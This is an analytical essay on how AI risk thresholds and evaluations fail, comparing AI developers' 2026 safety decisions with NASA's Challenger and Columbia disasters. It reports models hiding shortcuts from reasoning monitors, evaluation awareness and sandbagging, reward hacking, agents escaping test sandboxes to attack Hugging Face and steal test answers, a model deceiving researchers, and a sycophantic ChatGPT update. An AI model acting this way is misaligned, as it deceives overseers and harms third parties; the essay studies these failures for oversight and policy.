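Comparing a measurement with a threshold caused trouble in 2026. One of Anthropic's thresholds is meant to give early warning that AI is automating AI research. The company's public report in August acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic hedged more in the unpublished version, where it estimated a speed-up slightly below twofold and suspected that this was too high, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 using one of the company's indicators.

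No measurement of this kind is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on its assessment inside the company, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low. But it found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. An official who read only "not yet" would have assumed they were still some way below it.

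### When models outgrow the tests

A test is saturated when the best models pass nearly all of it. After that, its results give only a lower bound on a model's ability. METR (2026) noted in a progress report that the tasks behind its original time horizons mostly took people eight hours or less. A model with a horizon of 30 hours and one with a horizon of 300 would both pass almost all of them. This is also why the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had such a wide confidence interval.

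By June 2026, evaluators were running out of tasks hard enough to show a model's limits. METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its most difficult software tasks to get a quick upper limit on the model's abilities, but could not establish one. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved before. METR still judged that it probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. METR based this on having seen the model misread subtle instructions and focus on the wrong measures of success in an open-ended project, on the general trend, and on a small amount of further evidence from Anthropic. The conclusion was reasonable, but it rested partly on judgement and the developer's word, which testing is supposed to replace.

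Writing harder tasks is slow and expensive. Timing two specialists on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work, or nearly a million dollars at $300 an hour. At the pace METR reported in November, the best public models' time horizon would rise from 27 hours to 32 in less than a month, and they would then complete about half of the new tasks.

The November update by Kinniment and colleagues shows that money is only part of the difficulty. Models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR tests on coding and optimisation, so those people are no longer much use as a benchmark. The open-ended work in the update is harder to score because a computer can't mark it.

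The results on open-ended tasks were much less impressive than the time horizons. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its researchers judged none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reported. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticised claims about AI, welcomed the new tasks but said much more work was needed.

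These results are reassuring but hard to turn into a threshold. Six out of ten experts might like a research proposal, but no obvious score marks the point at which a company should strengthen its security. So the abilities that matter most for automating research are among the hardest to write rules about.

Developers whose tests have saturated may turn to softer evidence. For its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic surveyed staff about how they used Claude Opus 4.6, to support its view that the risk from automated research was very low. METR (2026) objected that the sample was small, the answer options were crude and one missing answer had been counted as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on that evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public report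 that the model had automated a key field. That evidence came too late to inform the decision to release the model.

### Ability that testers don't draw out

A model's score also depends on how hard the testers try. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to do its best, through better instructions, access to software, repeated attempts or extra training. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) examined techniques of this kind. Most of them improved test scores as much as using five times the training computation would have, and they usually cost less than 1% of the cost of training the model.

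A poor test result may mean that the model is weak, or that the testers had only a week and a standard set of instructions. After release, thousands of users can spend months finding better instructions. If the developer has published the model's weights, users can also retrain the model, and the developer cannot withdraw it.

Models can recognise that they are being tested, which evaluators call evaluation awareness. This could lead a model to behave unusually well or to hide what it can do. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, and warned that evaluation awareness may have weakened the alignment test results. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes, and that dangerous abilities or tendencies might change suddenly as models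 grow. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers elicitation and, in its chapter on weapons, deliberate underperformance.

So these companies know about the problem. They can reduce it by training a model specifically to do well on a dangerous task and seeing how far it gets, but this takes time just before a release, when there is usually little to spare.

### When the score improves but the risk does not

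A proxy is useful only while it changes along with what it is meant to measure. A school that wants healthier pupils might count sweet wrappers in the bins. If it starts punishing pupils for the wrappers, it will soon find fewer, partly because pupils hide them in their pockets.

Google made this mistake. Its developers look for cheating partly by reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run that penalised the model for taking shortcuts. The penalty was supposed to depend on what the model did, but because of an error it also applied to the written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, and an observer who watched only that figure would have thought the penalty had worked. But the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning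 them, which someone reading its reasoning would miss, rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

OpenAI had produced a similar effect on purpose. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, penalised a model whenever a second model found evidence of cheating in its reasoning. The model kept cheating but stopped writing about it. Google cites its own accident as one reason it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning. Google's researchers found the error because they had another way to count shortcuts, whereas a company with only one measure would have seen only the improvement.

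The same doubt applies to published safety scores. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training made a model safer or just taught it to do well on those tests.

### Counting computation

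When the European Union added a separate category for general-purpose models to the AI Act, it needed a way to identify the riskiest ones without waiting for agreement on tests. It chose a simpler proxy, the amount of computation used in training. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if that amount exceeds 10^25 arithmetic operations.

Developers can estimate this number before training begins. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in the training data, and then by six. By this rule, a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens uses 6 × 100 billion × 17 trillion operations, which is just over the limit. The measure needs no elicitation, and a model can't underperform on it.

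But the threshold counts only the computation used in training. Since late 2024, developers have made large gains by letting finished models compute for longer in use, either by reasoning at length or by making many attempts. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. With about 172 times as much computation, it scored 87.5%, cutting its errors by almost half. Training computation was the same both times. In the 20-step example, making ten attempts instead of one raises the chance of at least one success from 12% to 73% without any change to the model.

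A model can also become much more capable while staying below the compute threshold. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold. A month later DeepSeek released R1, made by training V3 to reason at length. R1 matched OpenAI's best public reasoning model on several mathematics and programming tests. The extra training almost certainly used too little computation to bring the total up to the threshold.

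The drafters anticipated some of this. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and it can change the threshold. A developer whose model is above it can argue that the model is harmless. The threshold is useful as a first filter because it is easy to apply and hard to dispute. It becomes dangerous if officials assume that a model below it has been checked.

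### Categories that disappear

A threshold can also fail because the company stops using it. OpenAI's original 2023 framework tracked four kinds of risk, including persuasion, a model's power to change what people believe. In the AI Digest survey, the median forecaster gave a 40% chance that OpenAI would raise its persuasion rating from medium to high during 2025. That forecast can't be checked because OpenAI removed the category that April, as Epoch AI noted.

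OpenAI said it would instead handle persuasion through its rules for how models should behave, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. That may well be a better approach, since persuasion is hard to test and the harm often depends on who is using the model. Still, outsiders lost a published rating they could have followed from year to year.

Companies also change their thresholds. Between its February and August 2026 reports, Anthropic updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. A company should revise its thresholds as it learns more about a risk, but if it changes one while models are getting close to it, readers can no longer tell from the verdict alone how much the models have changed. Publishing the result under both the old and new thresholds would solve this with little extra work.

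The last step, applying the safeguards, can fail even if the rest of the process works. In its August report, Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous biological and chemical requests. The gap had lasted eleven months before the company noticed, according to a blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company had categorized the risk correctly and decided to act on it, but was mistaken about how much protection it had.

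### Why METR agreed that the risk was low

In October 2026 METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). It assessed Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what their developers intend. The reviewers had only the company's internal report to work from and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

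Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards or its alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

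This conclusion is much less reassuring than "low risk" suggests. If a model is safe because of how its developer trained it, a more capable successor trained the same way might also be safe, but if it is safe because it can't do much harm, that argument stops holding once a successor is capable enough. The second argument also depends on knowing what the model can't do, which saturated tests no longer establish. METR had failed to find an upper limit for Mythos 5 four months earlier.

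The reviewers' doubts mean that tests finding no danger should no longer reassure anyone, but the doubts are not evidence that the models were dangerous.

### When tests overstate the danger

Tests can also overstate progress. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that about 34% of the tasks behind the time-horizon graph have public solutions. A model may have seen some of these in training, so its score may partly reflect memory. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, but these mostly cover programming and mathematics. Companies have concentrated on these subjects because a computer can check the answers. Progress may not have accelerated as much in other subjects.

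The best evidence of overstatement comes from biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. Participants attempted tasks in a real laboratory that together resembled the work of producing a virus. Half could use the internet and AI models from mid-2025, and the other half had only the internet. About 5% of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with almost 7% of the others, a difference that chance could easily explain.

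This result should lower estimates of how much those models helped beginners. Written tests had suggested a larger effect. In a 2025 Anthropic trial, people with access to Claude Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as a control group on written plans for acquiring a biological weapon. But a plan is only a proxy for the ability to make a weapon, and people who can write a good one may still fail at lab work such as growing cell cultures.

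The trial does not rule out a modest benefit. Only nine people met the all-or-nothing measure of completing the whole series, so the study would probably have missed even a doubling of the success rate. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of those differences was statistically significant either. Combining the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from a moderate hindrance to a large benefit.

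Developers had by then decided not to wait for such evidence. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached its threshold for helping people make biological weapons. OpenAI did much the same in July with ChatGPT agent, which it treated as "high" capability in biology although it had no definitive evidence that a beginner could use the product to cause severe harm. That higher rating, which surprised the AI Digest forecasters, was a precaution, so it is weak evidence that beginners could do more than before. In October 2026 Dario Amodei defended Anthropic's biological safeguards in a reply reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He cited "concerning results in bio uplift trials" and possible attempts at misuse that the company had blocked.

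Precautions like these can inconvenience legitimate biologists, whose requests the filters sometimes refuse. They may still have been worthwhile, because even a small chance of a pandemic justifies a good deal of inconvenience. The trial ran in the summer of 2025, and its results appeared the following February. A developer that waited for the results before taking precautions would have released newer models in the meantime. It would then have known that its old models gave beginners little help, but not whether the new ones gave more.

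## How warning signs inside an organisation come to be treated as normal

Developers that tighten their safeguards on incomplete evidence treat a doubtful result as a warning, but organisations can also get used to results that once alarmed them. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually come to accept a known anomaly as a normal risk. She developed the idea in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986 after engineers had advised against it. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, and all seven people aboard died.

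After years of reading NASA's documents, Vaughan concluded that the managers had mostly followed the rules, and that years of small, properly documented decisions had made the launch look acceptable. She had at first suspected something close to the popular explanation, that managers under schedule pressure had knowingly broken safety rules.

### The O-rings on Challenger

Two solid-fuel boosters helped lift the shuttle. Morton Thiokol built them in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings, one a backup, sealed each joint to keep the hot gas inside. The design assumed that the gas would not damage the rings at all.

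On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, gas eroded one ring by 0.053 inches, about a fifth of its thickness. Engineers investigated and blamed small holes in the putty that shielded it. In tests, a ring with nearly twice as much cut away still sealed, and a second ring served as backup, so they accepted erosion within the tested limit. When erosion recurred and the shuttle came home safely, this seemed to confirm their analysis. Eventually reviewers expected erosion and asked only whether the latest damage was worse than what they had already accepted.

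| Flight | Damage | Response |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Erosion of one O-ring | Investigated, then accepted |
| February 1984 | Erosion in two joints | Accepted as within the tested limit |
| January 1985, the coldest launch so far | Hot gas got past the first ring in two joints | Accepted, with a note that cold made this more likely |
| April 1985 | Gas burned through one ring and damaged its backup | NASA imposed a formal bar on launching, then waived it six times in a row |

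Before the Challenger accident, some people at NASA had argued that the O-rings had a "safety factor of three" because erosion reached only a third of the depth at which a ring would fail. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the presidential commission that investigated the accident, rejected this argument. He replied that if a bridge is designed to carry a load without cracking, and a beam cracks a third of the way through, the bridge has no safety factor, because the crack shows that the designers did not understand something.

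The safe flights were weak evidence too. NASA had flown 24 in a row before Challenger's last launch. Even if every launch had a 1 in 25 chance of destroying the shuttle, the chance of a run that long would be 38%.

On the evening before that launch, forecasters expected temperatures well below freezing. Thiokol's engineers feared that the rubber rings would seal too slowly in the cold, and the company advised NASA by telephone not to launch below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the rings on the coldest earlier flight. NASA's managers objected strongly. One asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. They pointed out that gas had got past a ring on a warm day, and that Thiokol had certified the erosion as acceptable. Thiokol's managers asked for a private discussion, overruled their engineers and approved the launch.

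The engineers had better evidence than they managed to present. NASA had recovered the boosters from 23 flights, and seven of these flights had damage in the joints between booster segments. The argument that evening focused on the damaged flights, which had launched in both cold and warm weather. The effect of temperature is much clearer when the undamaged flights are included, because all four flights launched below 65°F had damage, compared with three of the 19 warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would have been about 1 in 250.

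Vaughan thinks the earlier decisions made the engineers' case very hard to win. NASA expected numbers, and the engineers had mainly photographs of soot and a worry about cold rubber. They were also contradicting reviews in which their own company had repeatedly called the joints safe. Charles Perrow, another sociologist of accidents, thought this explanation gave too much weight to culture and too little to power, since managers had overruled engineers who plainly told them not to launch. Habituation explains why the shuttle was still flying with those joints in 1986, while power explains much of what happened during the telephone call.

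### Columbia

NASA redesigned the joint, set up a new safety office and flew 87 more missions without losing a crew. Then, on 1 February 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, and another seven people died. A piece of insulating foam had fallen off the fuel tank during launch and made a hole in the left wing.

NASA required that the tank not shed debris that could damage the shuttle. Foam from the tank struck the shuttle on the first flight, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found evidence of lost foam on 65 of the 79 missions for which it had usable pictures. Technicians repaired the damage after each landing, so foam came to look like a maintenance problem. In October 2002 a large piece hit one of the boosters. Managers declined to give the strike the formal status that would have required them to resolve it before the next launch, and the shuttle flew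 again the following month.

Foam broke off during Columbia's last launch and hit its wing. Engineers saw the strike on film and asked three times for pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers turned them down, partly because foam had never caused a disaster. NASA had fixed the booster joint that failed on Challenger, but it still treated safe returns as proof that the shuttle was safe. The accident investigation board, which the sociologist Diane Vaughan advised, concluded that NASA had not corrected the organisational causes of the Challenger accident. For example, the safety office set up after Challenger depended on the shuttle programme for much of its money.

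### Incubation and hindsight

In Vaughan's account, somebody notices an anomaly and accepts it. The British sociologist Barry Turner had already described a broader pattern in *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), based on official reports of British accidents. He found that most disasters followed an "incubation period", often lasting years, when events that conflicted with people's beliefs about a danger built up without anyone understanding them. Some went unnoticed because people were watching a different hazard. In other cases, several people each knew part of what was happening but nobody knew all of it, or outsiders gave warnings that the organisation did not take seriously.

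At Aberfan in Wales, a heap of coal waste slid onto a school in 1966 and killed 144 people, most of them children. Local officials had written to the National Coal Board in 1963 about the danger to the school, and parts of the heap had slipped before.

Such warnings are easy to find once you know where to look. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a little-known nineteenth-century war. Those who were told how it ended rated that outcome as more likely than those who were not, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know. Turner and Vaughan also started from disasters, so their cases have the same bias as Christensen's examples of disruption. Most anomalies that an organisation accepts do no harm. The Columbia board counted more than 4,000 shuttle parts whose failure could kill the crew. More than 3,000 of them were flying with waivers, so a waiver alone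 was a poor sign of which part would fail.

The best answer to this objection is evidence from before the accident. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, wrote to his managers that failing to fix the joint could result in a catastrophe with loss of life. He had picked out that joint from thousands of parts six months before it failed.

### The ChatGPT update that felt "off"

AI companies also have to decide whether to launch a model when test results and people's judgement disagree. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the main model in ChatGPT. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

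According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately. One trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Together, the changes weakened the main training signal that had limited sycophancy.

The finished model did well in most of OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers, however, said that its behaviour felt slightly off. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI gave the good results more weight than the unease of a few testers and launched the model, which it later described as "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April it was clear that the model was misbehaving. OpenAI changed the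 model's instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday.

Like Thiokol's engineers, the testers had a worry while the other side had data. But this was one bad decision, which OpenAI reversed within days. Normalisation would require the company to accept the problem, carry on, and judge later models against the lower standard. OpenAI instead promised to treat problems such as deception and sycophancy as reasons to block a launch, even when user trials look good.

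The circumstances were also unusually favourable to the company, because millions of people could see the flattery for themselves and the old version was ready to go back into service. Outsiders cannot complain about a fault that appears only in internal testing.

### Before the attack on Hugging Face

The faults that OpenAI missed in 2026 were of this less visible kind. In July, thousands of its AI agents escaped the closed environment where it was testing them, and hundreds took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). Fortune (2026) reported that they were trying to steal the answers to a test OpenAI had set them.

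The activity that led to the attack began in May, according to a timeline in Fortune (2026). The main attack started on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intruder had affected its data. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and a day later the company discovered that the intruder was its own agents.

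Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), citing the company's technical report, reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* quotes OpenAI as saying that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

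Some warnings are more explicit than a single odd log entry. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the opening of a New York Times investigation. It reports that months before the attack, two employees emailed top executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said that OpenAI added no security measures. They spoke anonymously, but the Times saw the messages. Like Boisjoly in his letter, they identified the right weakness in advance.

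This was only partly normalisation of deviance. If staff saw agents breaking out in May and June and decided that such behaviour was tolerable, Vaughan's steps fit well. But OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and did not monitor every training run in which models used tools. Turner's incubation period describes those gaps better, because people can't get used to something they never see. The executives' reported answer fits neither theory very well. It looks more like an ordinary decision to put the schedule first, the kind of behaviour that Perrow emphasised.

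A model that earns a reward for breaking a rule becomes more likely to break it again, whereas surviving one flight did not make an O-ring more likely to erode on the next. An anomaly in AI training can therefore get worse while engineers are still deciding whether to accept it. According to The Next Web, OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment when the proper tools failed.

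OpenAI first treated the attack mainly as a security problem. It later decided that the cause was misalignment, because when tasks were hard, models had turned to methods their developers did not intend (*The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*). The new label is probably more accurate. But in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) worry that investigators who concentrate on the models' behaviour will overlook the managers who decided how to build and run the tests. Vaughan's work supports their concern. If the commission had explained the Challenger accident entirely by the effect of cold on rubber, it would have missed why NASA was flying with a faulty joint.

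Anthropic and Meta had similar incidents. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found three cases in which its models had reached the internet, according to the Chinese news site 千龙网 (*OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练*, 2026). Two affected companies had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had hacked an outside system after a testing contractor made a configuration error (Office of Rep. Lieu, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*, 2026).

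A former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA argued in *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (Oman Observer, 2026) that incidents like these are easy to dismiss because none caused serious harm. NASA's managers dismissed the foam for the same reason.

### Two pauses and a shelved model

After the attack, OpenAI stopped the final stage of training for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release. In August it also put its largest planned training run on hold, partly because of preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the company's "critical" threshold for hacking ability. The new monitoring used about 20% as much computation as the work it monitored. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that Anthropic said at the time it did not need to slow down. By late September, however, Anthropic had paused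 non-essential training and moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability teams, according to 千龙网.

This first pause is weaker evidence than it seems, because nearly every organisation stops after a public disaster. NASA grounded the shuttle for more than two and a half years after Challenger and still lost Columbia. A better test is how an organisation responds to a small anomaly that hurts nobody, because habituation starts there.

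On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training reached a public chatbot although it was not supposed to have internet access. The company's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later, according to 千龙网. In July, the first alert had come 11 days after the main attack began. OpenAI abandoned the training run. It then stopped all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, until it had closed the gap and tested the system again. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company as saying that its safety case had assumed models could not reach the live internet. Training resumed on 1 October, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked*.

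When an event contradicted an assumption, OpenAI stopped work instead of widening the margin, which is almost the reverse of what NASA did with the O-rings. But the circumstances made stopping easier. OpenAI had by then admitted to dozens of other incidents, some affecting government websites, and officials were investigating it, so carrying on would have looked terrible. The pause also exposed a failure, since the agent had got out despite the August improvements. Kahn notes that outside researchers had found signs of another possible incident on the same weekend, which OpenAI had not confirmed.

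OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is probably the best evidence that a warning could change a release. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that OpenAI confirmed the decision on 28 September because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, cites the Wall Street Journal as reporting that the model had tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks in internal tests. OpenAI had expected to launch it in October as a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra.

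In 2025 OpenAI had released GPT-4o despite its testers' doubts, but this time it gave up GPT-6.1 Astra before the public had used it. OpenAI still had new products to sell, though, because GPT-6 Astra and two smaller models had come out that same month. The decision also didn't test the hardest part of its 2025 promise, which was to listen to testers when the scores look good, because GPT-6.1 Astra's test results were bad.

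OpenAI's record changes over the year. The reported reply to the two employees and the missed signs before July suggest that it tolerated poor oversight, whether through habit or haste. By September, its decisions suggest that it was stopping when warned. But it made those decisions within about ten weeks of a public humiliation. NASA was also very careful in the first years after Challenger, so OpenAI's caution may not last.

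### Evidence that would separate habit from caution

The most useful figure would be how often a serious safety objection changes a release. Suppose a company plans 20 releases in a year and its staff object to ten. If it delays, alters or cancels four of those ten, objections clearly matter. If it launches all ten unchanged, either the staff are far too nervous or the company has learned to ignore them. The behaviour of those ten models after release would help show which.

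The share of objections that succeed can mislead if people stop objecting. If staff become frightened and object only to the two worst releases, and the company stops both, the share rises from 40% to 100% even though fewer problems reach the people in charge. The number of objections therefore matters as much as the share that succeed.

This is a current concern at OpenAI. Around the beginning of October it fired three members of its safety staff, two of whom had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the three wrote in a joint letter that such abrupt dismissals were "chilling the open culture" of the company. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to audit the incident. He said the company had told him he was fired because of his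 communication with METR. OpenAI said that all three had repeatedly broken its rules on handling information, and did not link the firings to METR or to the investigation. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but even if the firings were justified, staff who believe otherwise may not raise their next concern.

It would also help to know whether the standard is changing. Suppose reviewers ask only whether a new model deceives its testers noticeably more often than the last one did. Successive models that deceive testers in 2%, 3%, 4%, 5% and 6% of tests might all pass, although the last does so three times as often as the first. A limit fixed before the first model would reveal the drift, as would a published series of results that included the models a company decided not to release. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI now argues for written safety documentation before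 any frontier training run continues, and this documentation could provide part of such a record.

Finally, one would need to know what people were thinking when they let a warning pass. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the company's technical report on the attack contains essentially none of its employees' reasoning. Vaughan could overturn the popular account of Challenger only because investigators had collected NASA's memos and questioned the people who wrote them. According to Nguyen and colleagues, a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general are now investigating OpenAI. If these investigators obtain the messages from May and June 2026, they may learn whether staff had decided that the early break-outs were acceptable or had never connected them.

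## Why governments learn late, and the case for waiting

The US officials investigating OpenAI are studying an attack that has already happened. A year earlier, they would have had much weaker evidence to justify stepping in. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can easily change it but cannot foresee its effects. By the time the effects are obvious, factories, jobs and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

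Cars were one of Collingridge's examples. In the 1900s a British royal commission thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. By the time the larger problems became clear, planners had built whole towns around the car. Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve the dilemma. He advised governments to prefer choices they could later reverse cheaply. A hospital that adopts AI to read scans, for example, might keep enough trained staff to go back to reading them by hand.

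In July 2026 a panel of 40 scientists, which the UN General Assembly had set up the year before, gave governments a similar warning about AI. Policymakers need evidence to make good decisions, but by the time they have it, it may be too late to act. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) calls this an "evidence dilemma". The panel considered it serious but "not insurmountable".

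A related difficulty, the pacing problem, is that law changes more slowly than technology. Even a government that understood a new model perfectly might finish its rules after the model was obsolete. Better evidence would help with the Collingridge dilemma but wouldn't speed up a legislature. Faster procedures would only let an ill-informed government pass misguided rules sooner.

### How far a capability moves during a delay

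If a capability doubles at a steady rate, its growth during a delay is:

growth = 2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

METR's two doubling times for AI time horizons, seven months in early 2025 and 3.6 months in November 2026, give very different results:

| Delay | Growth if doubling takes 7 months | Growth if doubling takes 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 1 year | 3.3 times | 10 times |
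| 2 years | 11 times | about 100 times |

If a government spent two years writing a rule for models that can do tasks that take a person one hour, models at the older pace of progress would be able to do 11-hour tasks by the time it finished. At the newer pace, they would be able to do tasks that take a person two and a half working weeks. The government would then have to finish in about a year to keep the increase in task length to elevenfold.

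Two years would also be quick. The European Union's AI Act took 52 months to get from the Commission's proposal to the first duties for general-purpose models. At the seven-month doubling pace, 52 months brings growth of about 170 times.

The UN panel's report shows how quickly evidence becomes outdated. It put the doubling time at four to seven months, but within five months METR had reported a faster rate of 3.6 months. Over two years, doubling every four months produces 64-fold growth, while doubling every 3.6 months produces about 100-fold growth. The panel plans to publish shorter briefs between its annual reports, and its first comprehensive report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026).

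However, the danger a model poses depends not only on its capability but also on who can use it, what they want and how well their targets are defended. A horizon 100 times as long therefore does not make a model 100 times as dangerous. The danger may hardly change while a model gets much better at programming, or it may jump when the model becomes able to finish one particular attack. Some rules also remain useful as models improve. A requirement to report break-ins within three days works equally well for models with one-hour and 100-hour horizons, whereas a list of approved tests may be useless within a year.

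### Models that officials haven't seen

The formula starts from the moment officials know what the best models can do, and most officials find out late. In April 2026 Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was too dangerous to release. Officials who wanted to know what AI could do that week could try a weaker public model or rely on Anthropic's account.

A few government testers, such as those at Britain's AI Security Institute, get earlier access. But the UN panel found that government experts mainly receive test data that developers choose to share, and that developers largely design the safety tests themselves. Even outside evaluators may be unable to pass on what they learn, as when Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence in October. Keeping a dangerous model from the public is sensible, but it means fewer outsiders know how fast AI is improving.

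This delay adds to the time needed to write a rule. If officials are six months behind the developers and then take two years to write a rule, the total is 30 months. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, growth over those 30 months is about 320-fold, compared with about 100-fold over two years.

Many officials probably have little experience with even the public models. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that AI use in the US government had accelerated but remained concentrated in a handful of large agencies. The United Nations panel says that most governments in advanced economies lack the technical staff to understand rapid changes in technology and adapt their rules.

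### What governments had done by September 2026

In late September the New York Times published "As A.I. Accelerates, Governments Are Increasingly Being Left Behind", based on more than 20 interviews with lawmakers, technologists and policy experts. *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights* (Parekh, 2026) summarizes the article as describing one of the widest gaps ever between a technology and the policies meant to govern it. A British member of parliament told the newspaper that governments think in years, not in weeks or months.

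Some of the delay was in legislatures. In April two members of Congress, one from each party, drafted a bill to require safety tests of AI models. Five months later it was on hold, along with dozens of other proposals. After the attack on Hugging Face, Representative Ted Lieu filed a bill to require a kill switch, but too few colleagues were interested. The chairman of the House committee responsible for such bills said a vote on AI legislation would probably have to wait until 2027.

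The European Union had the AI Act but had been slow to staff it. The European Commission's AI safety unit had about 40 people, and the Commission appointed the Act's scientific panel on frontier models only in June 2026, ten months after the duties for general-purpose models began. The Act also largely exempts research and testing done before a model is released in Europe. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so it was unclear whether the Act covered the attack.

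UN India's *AI explained* counts more than 40 AI governance frameworks and sets of ethical guidelines worldwide but notes that people rarely test whether they work, so a shortage of rules was not the whole problem.

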